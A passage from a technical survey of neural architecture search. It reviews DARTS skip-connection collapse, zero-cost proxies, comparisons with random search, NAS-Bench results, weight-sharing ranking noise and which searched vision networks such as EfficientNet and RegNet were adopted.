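|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations selected in advance | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% |

On the full DARTS space, the stronger penalties left the error on CIFAR-10 at about 2.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they lowered it from 20.6% to 18.0%. Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS on CIFAR-10, so its good results there seem to depend partly on settings people had chosen for that dataset.

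The collapse occurred in more than one team's set-up. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found a strong correlation between test error and the share of skip connections across five runs of DARTS. In *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), a deeper search network made the problem worse, and in the worst case all 16 selected operations were skip connections.

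Other teams dealt with the skip connections directly. *DARTS+* (2019) stops the search as soon as a normal cell contains two of them. P-DARTS, as described in *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), randomly drops skip connections during the search, often at first and less often later. In *DARTS-* (2020), Chu, Wang and colleagues criticised stopping rules based on signals such as curvature, because a badly chosen threshold rejects good architectures. They added an extra skip connection alongside each mixture, so that the skip connection inside the mixture no longer had an unfair advantage.

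A rule like the one in *DARTS+* works, but it reintroduces human knowledge of what a good cell looks like into the search, which no longer has to determine how many skip connections to use.

### Scoring networks before any training

Zero-cost proxies avoid even the shared training by scoring a network while its weights are still random, usually on a single batch of data. Joe Mellor and colleagues proposed the first in 2020, and it took about five seconds to score each architecture.

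One version of their score, which *ZAPS* (2026) summarises, uses network units that are either on or off for a given image. The program records which of these units are on for each image in the batch and builds a matrix $K$, in which each entry compares two images and counts the units in the same state for both. The score is $\ln \det K$. With two images and four units, identical patterns make every entry 4, so the determinant is 0 and the score is minus infinity. If the patterns differ on two units, the determinant is $4^2 - 2^2 = 12$ and the score is about 2.5. A high score means that the untrained network already responds differently to different images, which should make them easier to learn.

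Other proxies add up the sizes of the gradients after one batch, or estimate how much the loss would change if individual weights were removed. One proxy, Synflow, uses no data. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah et al., 2021) added proxies to ordinary search methods and matched the accuracy of the best earlier result on NAS-Bench-101 four times as quickly. NAS-Bench-101 is a table of 423,624 architectures with their recorded CIFAR-10 results.

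But do these scores measure anything deeper than size? Larger networks tend to be more accurate, and counting parameters takes no batch of data. The ICLR Blog Track's *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022) compared six proxies with two trivial measures, the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations per input. It used rank correlation with the accuracy after full training, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are some of the results:

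| Measure | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 projected onto a sphere | Recognising objects | Reconstructing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synflow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Mellor and colleagues' first score | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Fisher, based on gradients | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

(The first two columns use one search space and the last two another.)

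The count of arithmetic operations had the best average rank among the eight measures across 12 combinations of search space and task. No proxy was reliably better than the trivial measures. Synflow partly measures parameter count, since Ning and colleagues proved that its value rises with the number of parameters.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 28 tasks and 13 measures, again including the two trivial ones. A later version of Mellor and colleagues' score and the count of arithmetic operations had the highest correlations with accuracy overall. In the DARTS search space, parameter count had a correlation of 0.95 with Mellor's score and 0.99 with another proxy, Zen-Score, but only 0.47 with accuracy.

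Combining the proxies worked much better. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a model to predict accuracy from 100 fully trained architectures. On CIFAR-100, its rank correlation was 0.64 when it used only a description of each architecture, and 0.91 when it also used all 13 proxies. However, most proxies already did well in this search space, and the method wasn't zero-cost because it needed those 100 training runs. *ZAPS* still describes the predictive power of individual proxies as varying considerably between search spaces and datasets.

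### Cheaper scores or better choices

Most of the reduction in search compute came from making each evaluation less demanding, and little came from choosing better architectures to evaluate. The newer programs used more trials than the older ones, whereas better choices would have let them use fewer. In the Penn Treebank search, ENAS made 150 passes through the data and, at the typical 2,000 controller steps per pass, scored at least 300,000 cells. Zoph and Le's controller had trained up to 15,000. ENAS used the same learning rule and about 20 times as many trials, but finished in ten hours on one GPU.

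Zero-cost search followed the same pattern. *Zen-NAS* (2021) reports that its search took 0.5 GPU-days. In its comparison of proxies, each search ran for 96,000 steps, nearly five times the number of networks in an AmoebaNet run.

Liu and colleagues credited the efficiency of DARTS to gradient descent, meaning that it chose architectures better, but their results give this limited support. With 4 GPU-days each, DARTS reached a test error of 2.76% and ENAS, which doesn't use gradients to choose architectures, reached 2.91%. The 0.15-point difference is about one standard error on 10,000 test images. They also gave 4 GPU-days to random search, which briefly trained 24 architectures, kept the best and reached 3.29%. DARTS was half a point better, but it also had shared weights, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing architectures better and how much from scoring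 them with less compute.

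## Search methods compared with random search, 2019 to 2022

The methods that replaced the thousand-GPU-day searches had been tested little against randomly chosen architectures. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with one random architecture. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of eight random cells on Penn Treebank and the best of 24 on CIFAR-10. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, who had both worked on Hyperband, gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and a faster way to score architectures.

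### A stronger random baseline

Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search. One was ASHA, which trains many random architectures briefly and continues training only the most promising. They trained each architecture for between 1 and 300 epochs, promoting the best quarter at each step. On Penn Treebank, ASHA tried over 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days, or about nine minutes each. On CIFAR-10, it tried over 700 in 9 GPU-days.

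The other version used shared weights, but without ENAS's controller or DARTS's gradient-based choice of architectures. For each small batch of training data, the program updated the weights of one random architecture. It then used the shared weights to score thousands of new random architectures and kept the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search four times, retrained the four winners and chose one for the final evaluation.

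| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as Liu and colleagues ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

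(The ENAS paper itself gives 55.8 for Penn Treebank.)

On Penn Treebank, DARTS had beaten Liu and colleagues' random search by 3.7 points of perplexity. Random search with early stopping cut that lead to 0.7 points, and random search with shared weights eliminated it. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search with new random seeds, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a larger difference than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping.

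DARTS still beat random search on CIFAR-10, but a better random search baseline halved its lead from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.25. Random search with shared weights came closer to DARTS. The network chosen in its first run averaged 2.85% test error over ten trainings, but results across six runs ranged from 2.85% to 3.00% and averaged 2.92%. Li and Talwalkar also report 2.85% for random search with early stopping, next to 2.89% for ENAS, but that 2.85% is the best of ten trainings, which averaged 3.03%.

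When both methods used DARTS's own settings for the shared weights, the gradients in DARTS helped on CIFAR-10 but not on Penn Treebank. On Penn Treebank, four random searches averaged a validation perplexity of 65.9 after 300 epochs, and four DARTS searches averaged 66.0. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 3.45%, compared with 2.94% for DARTS. Random search improved to 3.03% only after Li and Talwalkar tried several settings, including longer training and a wider network, and the reported GPU-days leave out that tuning.

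A hand-designed language model still beat all the cells found by these searches, with a perplexity of 54.4, though its improved output layer would probably have helped those cells too. An ordinary LSTM with hyperparameters tuned by ASHA, which is a more direct comparison, reached 56.3. As with Zoph and Le's cell, tuning the standard design worked about as well as searching for a new one.

### Code, seeds and repeated runs

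Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018. They looked for the search code, the code for training the final network, the random seeds, and a record of any hyperparameter tuning. Six papers came with both kinds of code. None came with the seeds, so nobody could rerun a search and get exactly the published architecture and score.

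This standard is strict, and a result that fails it isn't necessarily wrong. DARTS failed it too, yet the rerun got 2.78%, close to the published 2.76%. ENAS did worse, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and Talwalkar could match its published perplexity with the released code.

A more serious problem was that only two of the 12 papers reported anything beyond the best architecture found, presumably from a single search. If a method's results vary a lot, the best one is a poor guide to what the next user will get. The selection can also be unstable. Liu and colleagues chose their final DARTS cell after 100 epochs, but in the rerun of four searches, the cell with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest error after 600.

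### Searches against an average architecture

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested search methods against random sampling, which is easier to beat than random search. They ran each method ten times with different seeds and compared the results with ten random architectures trained in the same way. The methods included ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which learns to predict how well an architecture will perform.

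| Method | Penn Treebank validation perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.9 ± 1.9 | 96.79% ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.6 ± 2.5 | 96.62% ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 96.86% ± 0.17 |
| One random architecture | 60.1 ± 0.7 | 96.44% ± 0.19 |

On language, none of the three methods clearly beat a random cell, and NAO was significantly worse. On the CIFAR-10 image task, ENAS and NAO beat random sampling by about 0.4 points, a real gain but a small one for methods that are supposed to pick the best of a vast number of architectures. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the three significantly outperforms random sampling on images, but their own significance tests don't support that.

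Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, ran a broader version of this test, with eight methods on five image datasets. For each method they trained eight random architectures from its search space and eight that it had found, using the method's own training recipe for both. They then calculated the relative improvement,

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{method}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}.$$

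If random architectures average 97.0% accuracy and the searched ones 97.5%, the relative improvement is about 0.5%. Both groups use the same search space and training recipe, so the improvement can't be inflated by differences in either.

In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. The differences ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%. Only P-DARTS beat the random architectures on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2%, and its code limits each cell to at most two skip connections, a rule added by hand. The methods did better on CIFAR-10, where their developers had tuned them, than on some of the other datasets. The developers had not reported how much compute that tuning took for any of the eight methods.

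Yang and colleagues had noticed that the random baselines of different methods differed from one another by more than any method gained over its own baseline. They suspected the training recipes, so they took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 in ten different ways. Between a plain recipe and one with every available trick, accuracy rose by over 3 points. The largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, just 0.25 points below the best published result. (The full recipe also trained a wider network for two and a half times as long, so part of the 3 points came from compute and not from cleverness.)

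*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) drew the harshest conclusion, that architecture search "by and large does not work" and that poor statistics had kept researchers from noticing. It cited networks wired by random graph generators, some of which had matched the state of the art. The evidence above supports a narrower claim, that the popular methods added little in the popular search spaces. The cause could be the spaces, the scoring or the choice of architectures.

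### Narrow spaces and seed noise

The search spaces were part of the reason search methods gained little over random search. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with the usual training settings. Their accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%, so choosing the best of the 214 would have gained about half a point, on average, over choosing one at random.

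Yang and colleagues deliberately chose poor operations, replacing the search space's efficient convolutions with plain ones, some of them very large. The accuracies of the 56 architectures they sampled shifted by only 0.18 points. The researchers suspect that the human-designed layout of the cells accounts for most of the performance.

The random seed matters a lot when the differences between methods are this small. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the seed, and accuracy moved by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Changing the number of cells, as DARTS does at the end of every search, also changed the ranking, with some architectures moving 18 places out of 32.

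These figures are enough to estimate what a good search could show. If seed noise follows a normal distribution, an average difference of 0.13 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.115 for a single run. The spread of 0.23 among the 214 architectures includes this noise. Variances add, so the true differences between architectures have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.23^2 - 0.115^2} \approx 0.20 \text{ points}.$$

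About three-quarters of the variance is therefore real. Suppose a search trains $n$ random architectures once each and keeps the highest score. Let $m_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score will be $0.23\,m_n$ above the mean, but on average only three-quarters of that lead will survive retraining:

| Architectures trained | $m_n$ | Winner's score | Winner's true accuracy |
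|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97.38% | 97.30% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 97.61% | 97.46% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 97.78% | 97.59% |

If a new method were ten times as efficient as random search, so that 10 of its trials matched 100 random ones, it would improve the result by only about a sixth of a point. Results also vary between searches, because each search tries different architectures and the final training has its own seed. The difference between two single searches has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The better method would therefore lose about one in four single comparisons, and the gap would reach two standard errors after about nine searches with each method.

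If anything, assuming a normal distribution favors the new method. It predicts that the best of 214 scores would be about 97.67%, but the actual best was 97.56%, so the top scores in the real space differ even less than the normal distribution implies.

### How shared weights scramble the ranking

Noisy scoring was the other reason the searches did badly. Yu and colleagues measured the noise with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of architecture pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rankings from Yang and colleagues' two sets of seeds had a tau of 0.48, so they agreed on 74% of pairs.

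Shared weights did far worse than that. For recurrent cells, Yu and colleagues cut the search space down to 32 architectures and trained each one separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. Over ten runs, the ranking from shared weights had an average tau of −0.004 with the true ranking, no better than chance. For image cells, they used the NAS-Bench-101 table and found that the ranking got worse as more architectures shared the weights. The average tau fell from 0.441 in the smallest version of that space to 0.195 in the full one, where the two rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs.

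They then measured how much this hurt the searches. The best architecture from ten ENAS runs ranked 96,939th of the 423,624 in the table. A random architecture has a 77% chance of ranking lower, so the chance that ten random ones all rank lower is $0.77^{10}$, or 7%. Ten random architectures would therefore probably have included a better one than the ten ENAS searches found.

Yu and colleagues then kept ENAS's controller but replaced its shared-weight scores with the accuracies of separately trained networks from the table. Its best architecture now ranked 4,610th, and the chance of beating ten random picks rose from 7% to 90%. For NAO, the chance rose from 62% to 92%. The controller could choose well when given accurate scores, but those from the shared weights had been poor. Outside such a table, every accurate score takes a full training run.

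Some teams found shared weights more reliable. Bender and colleagues had reported a strong correlation for image cells, but Yu and colleagues attributed it to a different way of training the shared weights and a small sample of architectures. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) also found some correlation, but the ranking changed so much during the last ten epochs that the result depended heavily on when training stopped. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) tested 14 common training tricks and found that several made the ranking worse, while well-chosen hyperparameters helped a lot. Once the shared weights were properly trained, simple random search again did about as well as complex methods.

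### Adaptive search on a table of every architecture

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) is a table of results from trained networks, built so that researchers could compare search methods without training anything. Its cells have at most seven nodes, including the input and output, and at most nine connections. Each node between the input and output is either a convolution, in one of two small sizes, or a pooling operation. The team trained every distinct cell three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. This produced about 5 million trained networks and took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

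When a search program queries an architecture, the table returns the validation accuracy from one of its three training runs, picked at random to preserve seed noise. A simulated clock adds the training time. Ying and colleagues ran seven search methods 500 times each, with up to 115 simulated TPU-days per search. Actually training the networks would have taken over 900 TPU-years.

Evolution with ageing, SMAC, and BOHB did best. They began to beat random search after training the equivalent of about 25 architectures, and matched its final result about five times sooner. At that rate of training, random search had tried around 5,000 architectures by the end, so the three methods needed about 1,000 to match it. They kept improving afterwards, so they were more than five times faster at reaching harder targets.

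The other adaptive methods gained less. Reinforcement learning overtook random search at about the same point but then improved slowly, and TPE did no better than random search. Hyperband and BOHB lost their usual advantage from short runs, because an architecture's rank after a few epochs was only weakly correlated with its rank after 108. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with an evolutionary method, found the same weak correlation on this table, and found that evolutionary methods performed much better in this search space than BOHB or TPE.

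Adaptive search works here because similar cells have similar accuracy. The correlation between two cells' accuracies weakens as the number of changes between them grows, and disappears at about six. The best cell is statistically tied with 11 others. A random draw has roughly a one in 50,000 chance of landing on one of these 12, so random search would need about 150,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. But over a third of the space lies within six changes of one of them. Unlike random search, a program that moves step by step towards better cells can use the similarity between nearby cells.

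The evidence comes from small networks that reach at most 94.3% accuracy, well short of the best CIFAR-10 results at the time. For every method, the gap between the final cell and the best cell also varied about tenfold across the 500 runs, so a comparison of single runs could easily have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

Researchers can't use the table to test weight sharing directly. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) addressed this with a smaller space of 15,625 architectures that nearly any search method can use. Researchers still test new methods on both tables, as in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025).

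### Hill climbing with less noise

White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much of the difficulty came from noise. They used one of the simplest adaptive methods there is, local search or hill climbing:

1. Train a random architecture.
2. Train all its neighbours, the architectures that differ from it by one operation or connection.
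3. Move to the best neighbour if it is better, and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and start again elsewhere if any budget is left.

One study gave local search and several other methods 300 evaluations each and averaged the results over 200 runs. With the normal noisy scores, local search did about as well as Bayesian optimisation on NAS-Bench-101. Averaging each architecture's three recorded runs removed much of the noise, and local search then beat every other method tested, including evolution with ageing. The same happened on NAS-Bench-301, which predicts the accuracy of architectures in the much larger DARTS space.

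Hill climbing from each of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201 reached the best architecture 6.7% of the time with noisy scores and 47.4% of the time with averaged scores. Noise creates false peaks, which are architectures that look better than all their neighbours only because of a lucky run. Averaging reduced the number of peaks from 55 to 21.

Averaging three runs triples the compute for each architecture, but it raised the success rate sevenfold, so the extra compute was worthwhile here. White and colleagues could write local search in five lines of code. By rough arithmetic, a climb in this space tests a little over 100 architectures, so local search would find the best one after testing about 250 on average. Random draws without repetition would need about 7,800, or around 30 times as many.

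### The 2020 optimisation challenge

The largest gains over random search came from tuning hyperparameters. Turner and colleagues ran a contest on this in 2020. In the final, each program had 128 trials on each of 60 problems that the 65 teams had never seen. Each problem combined a type of model, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, with a dataset and a measure of error. The organisers ran every program at least 30 times on each problem, and the top 20 programs 100 times.

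For a program that reaches a loss of $f$ on a problem, the score is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{f - f_{\text{best}}}{f_{\text{random}} - f_{\text{best}}}\right),$$

where $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best loss known and $f_{\text{random}}$ is the median loss of a single random trial. A program that does no better than one random guess scores 0, and one that always finds the best known setting scores 100. The organisers averaged this over all the problems. They also pooled 256 runs of random search to work out how many random trials would give the same average:

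| Program | Score | Random trials for the same score | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (first place) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| NVIDIA (second place) | 92.9 | 12,089 | 94 |
| Twentieth place | 89.2 | 3,050 | 24 |
| TuRBO, free software | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22 |
| Scikit-Optimize, free software | 88.1 | 2,114 | 17 |
| Hyperopt, which uses TPE | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| OpenTuner, an evolutionary method | 76.9 | 156 | 1.2 |
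| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. All of the top 20 used a surrogate model, and all of the top ten combined several methods. NVIDIA's combination was especially simple, with half its suggestions coming from TuRBO, which models only a small region around the best result so far, and half from Scikit-Optimize. The two methods had speed-ups of 22 and 17 alone and 94 together. Turner and colleagues suspect that each method sometimes gets stuck on a problem where the other does well.

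Previous experience helped as well. The organisers had hidden the names of the hyperparameters, so programs couldn't recognise a familiar model. When they reran the contest with the names visible, the team AutoML.org could begin with settings that had worked for the same model on other problems, and its speed-up rose from 81 to 219. (Human experts have the same kind of advantage when they tune a model they know.)

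The factor of 121 comes from an average over 60 problems, so a few on which random search does very badly can pull it up. The median score was 88.7 for random search and 99.2 for the winner, so random search was already fairly good on a typical problem. The factor also counts only the 128 trials, not the work of tuning the programs beforehand. For example, Sazanovich, Nikolskaya and colleagues (2020) chose the settings of their third-placed entry with another Bayesian optimiser, using results from the practice rounds (*Solving Black-Box Optimization Challenge via Learning Search Space Partition*).

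That entry scored 97.6 on the practice server and 92.5 in the final. Since every team's score fell, Sazanovich and colleagues suspect that most of the programs had overfitted to the practice problems. The final problems may also have been harder, but it is hard to tell without a practice-server score for random search. Overfitting can't have inflated the published speed-ups, because they come from the final, where each team had one attempt.

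### Reconciling the two sets of results

Adaptive choice gained almost nothing over random search in one group of studies and a factor of five to a hundred in the other. These results are compatible because the studies differed in their search spaces, budgets, noise and targets.

Search had little to gain in the DARTS space because its designers had already excluded nearly all the bad architectures. The best of 214 random architectures was half a point better than the average. NAS-Bench-101 leaves more room for improvement, since its best cell is 1.2 points better than a cell modelled on ResNet, a strong human design. A space can also be too large for adaptive methods, as in the 117 tuning problems of 2016, where random search with twice the budget beat SMAC and TPE. Most of the contest's problems seem to have fallen between these extremes, with few hyperparameters and ranges wide enough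 for a bad guess to make results much worse.

Compute budgets also explain much of these results. Liu and colleagues' random search used four GPU-hours to score each CIFAR-10 architecture, so the 4 GPU-days they allowed a search were enough for 24 architectures. On NAS-Bench-101, the best adaptive methods only began to beat random search after about 25. If that carries over to the DARTS space, a search that trained each candidate separately would have run out of compute at about the point where adaptive methods start to help. ENAS and DARTS avoided this limit by scoring architectures with shared weights, which let them evaluate many more architectures but made the scores unreliable. Contest entrants didn't face this tradeoff because the models were small enough to train 128 times.

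Noise in the scores therefore depends partly on compute. ENAS's controller easily beat random choice when it had accurate scores, and hill climbing found the best architecture seven times as often when each score averaged three runs. A laboratory without enough compute for accurate scores loses some of the benefit of choosing well, and the methods in the weight-sharing studies were designed for that situation.

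The target matters at least as much. In the contest, random search needed 477 trials to match Hyperopt's score of 82 and 15,512 to match the winner's 93.5. The same pattern holds on NAS-Bench-101. The human-designed ResNet-like cell has an accuracy of 93.1%, which puts it in the top 5 to 13% of the table, judging by the ranks that Yu and colleagues list for similar accuracies. Random search would find a cell as good after 7 to 22 draws on average, before evolution starts to outperform it. Adaptive search therefore doesn't help in matching the human design, though it is nearly essential for finding one of the top dozen cells.

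## Which results of search were adopted in vision and tabular learning, 2018 to 2026

Another way to judge the searches is by whether people kept using their results, and the famous early ones did poorly. Torchvision, PyTorch's standard image library, offers pretrained versions of MnasNet, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, three families that came partly from search, but nothing from NASNet, AmoebaNet or DARTS. Keras, another popular library, does include NASNet. The three families that lasted all started from a search for networks that need little computation per image.

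### Searching with a phone in the loop

In *MnasNet* (2018), a team at Google searched for networks that run fast on a phone. Researchers had usually estimated speed by counting arithmetic operations, which can mislead badly. The small version of NASNet needs slightly less arithmetic than MobileNet, a hand-designed network, but takes 183 milliseconds per image on a Pixel phone, compared with MobileNet's 113. The team therefore timed every candidate on a real phone and rewarded the controller with

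$$\text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{latency}}{T}\right)^{-0.07},$$

where latency is the time per image and $T$ is the target, 75 milliseconds. The exponent comes from a rule of thumb. Doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% of its value, and the team wanted two such networks to earn the same reward. Solving $1.05 \times 2^w = 1$ gives $w \approx -0.07$.

MnasNet also changed the search space by allowing a different layer design in each block, whereas NASNet repeats the same cells throughout the network. The options stayed close to MobileNetV2, the leading hand-designed phone network. Each block could have at most one layer more or fewer than the corresponding MobileNetV2 block, and its layers could be at most a quarter wider or narrower.

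The controller tried about 8,000 networks, training each for five epochs on ImageNet. This took 4.5 days on 64 TPUs, or 288 TPU-days.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (hand-designed) | 72.0% | 75 ms |
| MobileNetV2, widened | 74.7% | 143 ms |
| NASNet, small version | 74.0% | 183 ms |
| NASNet's space with the new reward | 72.0% | 100 ms |
| MnasNet without squeeze-and-excitation | 74.5% | 77 ms |
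| MnasNet | 75.2% | 78 ms |

The fourth row is the most informative. In NASNet's space, searching with the new reward produced a network that was only as accurate as MobileNetV2 and a third slower. The search beat the human design only after people had rebuilt the space around that design. Squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed component that adjusts the weight of each channel, accounted for 0.7 points of the gain over MobileNetV2. The other 2.5 points could come from the controller's choices, the other options in the space and any difference in training. The team didn't run random search in the new space, so we can't separate these effects.

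*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes how a Google team started from MnasNet to build its larger model. A second program, NetAdapt, then trimmed the network step by step, each time making the cut with the best trade-off between accuracy and time saved. The team made the remaining changes by hand. It rearranged the last few layers, which saved 7 milliseconds, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved 2. It also changed the function that each unit applies to its input, which added about a millisecond and 0.7 points of accuracy.

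The resulting network matched MnasNet's 75.2% accuracy and ran in 51 milliseconds, compared with 71 for MnasNet, which the MnasNet team had measured at 78. Nearly half of the 20-millisecond reduction came from the two changes to the first and last layers, which were outside the program's search space. The new network's team said that how best to combine automatic search with human intuition was an open question.

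### EfficientNet: a searched base and a scaling rule

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched for one small network and enlarged it by a fixed rule. They used MnasNet's search space but rewarded low arithmetic instead of low phone latency, because they weren't targeting a particular device. The search produced EfficientNet-B0, which reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with about a tenth of the arithmetic of ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that reached 76.0%.

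A network can grow in depth (more layers), in width (more filters per layer) or in resolution (larger input images). Tan and Le increased all three together:

$$\text{depth} = \alpha^\phi, \quad \text{width} = \beta^\phi, \quad \text{resolution} = \gamma^\phi, \qquad \alpha \beta^2 \gamma^2 \approx 2.$$

A small grid search around B0 gave $\alpha = 1.2$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 1.15$. The amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width and resolution, so with these values each increase of 1 in $\phi$ roughly doubles it. The largest model, B7, reached 84.3% accuracy with 66 million parameters. The previous best, an enlarged AmoebaNet, needed 557 million parameters for the same accuracy and took six times as long per image on a CPU.

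Tan and Le also tested the rule on hand-designed networks. ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy when enlarged by the rule and 78.1% when only depth was increased, both with about four times the original arithmetic. B0 gained more from the rule, reaching 81.1% with it and at most 79.1% when only one dimension grew. MobileNetV2, enlarged by the rule, reached 77.4% with 1.3 billion operations per image, and B0 reached about the same accuracy with 0.4 billion. If the training was comparable, the base found by search needed about a third of the arithmetic.

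The training may not have been comparable. Tan and Le credit B7's advantage partly to training settings customised for EfficientNet, including a learned scheme for altering the training images.

### RegNet: studying random networks

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) compared the EfficientNets with their own RegNets. They retrained the EfficientNets in the same way as the RegNets, for 100 epochs with almost no regularisation, and retuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights for the EfficientNets.

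| EfficientNet | Published error | Error with plain recipe | RegNet with similar arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 23.7% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| B3 | 18.9% | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| B5 | 16.7% | 21.5% | 20.1% |

(The published errors are as Radosavovic and colleagues list them. Tan and Le's own table gives values 0.3 to 0.8 points lower.)

EfficientNet, the searched network, had a lower error than RegNet at the smallest size, where the search had been run. At larger sizes it had a higher error and was slower. On a GPU, a RegNet processed images about five times as fast as EfficientNet-B5, with a lower error. The plain training recipe probably put the large EfficientNets at a disadvantage, though. B5 did slightly worse than the smaller B4, which suggests that it needed more regularisation.

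People found the RegNet design by studying random samples. They began with a space of about $10^{18}$ networks, trained 500 random ones for 10 epochs each, and plotted the share of networks below each error level:

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i < e].$$

Then they looked for what the good networks had in common, restricted the space accordingly, and drew another 500 to see whether the whole curve had improved. Forcing two settings to be equal throughout the network made no difference, so they kept the simpler version. Requiring later stages to be wider and deeper helped. Finally, they noticed that width grew roughly linearly in the best networks, so they restricted the width of block $j$ to about $w_0 + w_a j$, rounded so that neighbouring blocks match. This left about $3 \times 10^8$ networks.

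In the final space, about 32 random draws were likely to include a good network. For the published models, the team drew 25 networks at each size and kept the best. The phone model had an error of 24.5%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet, 24.3% for AmoebaNet and 26.7% for DARTS. Most phone networks, however, were trained longer and with more elaborate recipes.

Few draws were needed because people had already learned which designs tended to work well. Radosavovic and colleagues estimate that training 100 of the small networks took about as much arithmetic as training one ResNet-50, which took them roughly 4 GPU-days. Six samples of 500 would then take around 120 GPU-days, well below NASNet's 2,000. The comparison leaves out the follow-up experiments and the time people spent looking at plots, so it doesn't give a clean speed-up factor. But this is one of the few cases where people and programs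 tackled nearly the same design problem with known amounts of compute, and people needed less.

### ResNet-RS: an old network with a new recipe

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) went further in *Revisiting ResNets* and kept the old architecture. Their team included Barret Zoph, who had started the wave of architecture searches in 2016. Changing only how they trained ResNet-200, a deeper version of a 2015 design, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small, widely used architectural changes, including squeeze-and-excitation, then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement.

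The order of the changes mattered, and someone testing one change at a time would have rejected both longer training and dropout. Extending training from 90 to 350 epochs lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and helped only with stronger regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points until the team reduced the penalty on large weights, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

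Bello and colleagues also rescaled the network, and the resulting models matched the EfficientNets' accuracy while running 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on TPUs. One of these models used 1.8 times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B6 but ran 2.7 times as fast, because TPUs handle its large, dense operations well and lose time moving data for EfficientNet's many small ones. Tan and Le's program had optimised the amount of arithmetic, which is very low in the networks it found but doesn't reliably predict speed. The MnasNet team had avoided this problem by timing networks on the device.

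Small experiments had also misled the designers of scaling rules. Widening a ResNet worked better than deepening it after 10 epochs of training, but deepening worked much better after 350. A search that relied on 10-epoch trials would have wrongly favored widening, no matter how well it chose which trials to run. Bello and colleagues advise training a few models of different sizes for the full duration instead, and argue that skipping the architecture search offsets the extra compute. Their own study was still large, since the widths, depths and resolutions they list allow 175 combinations at 350 epochs each.

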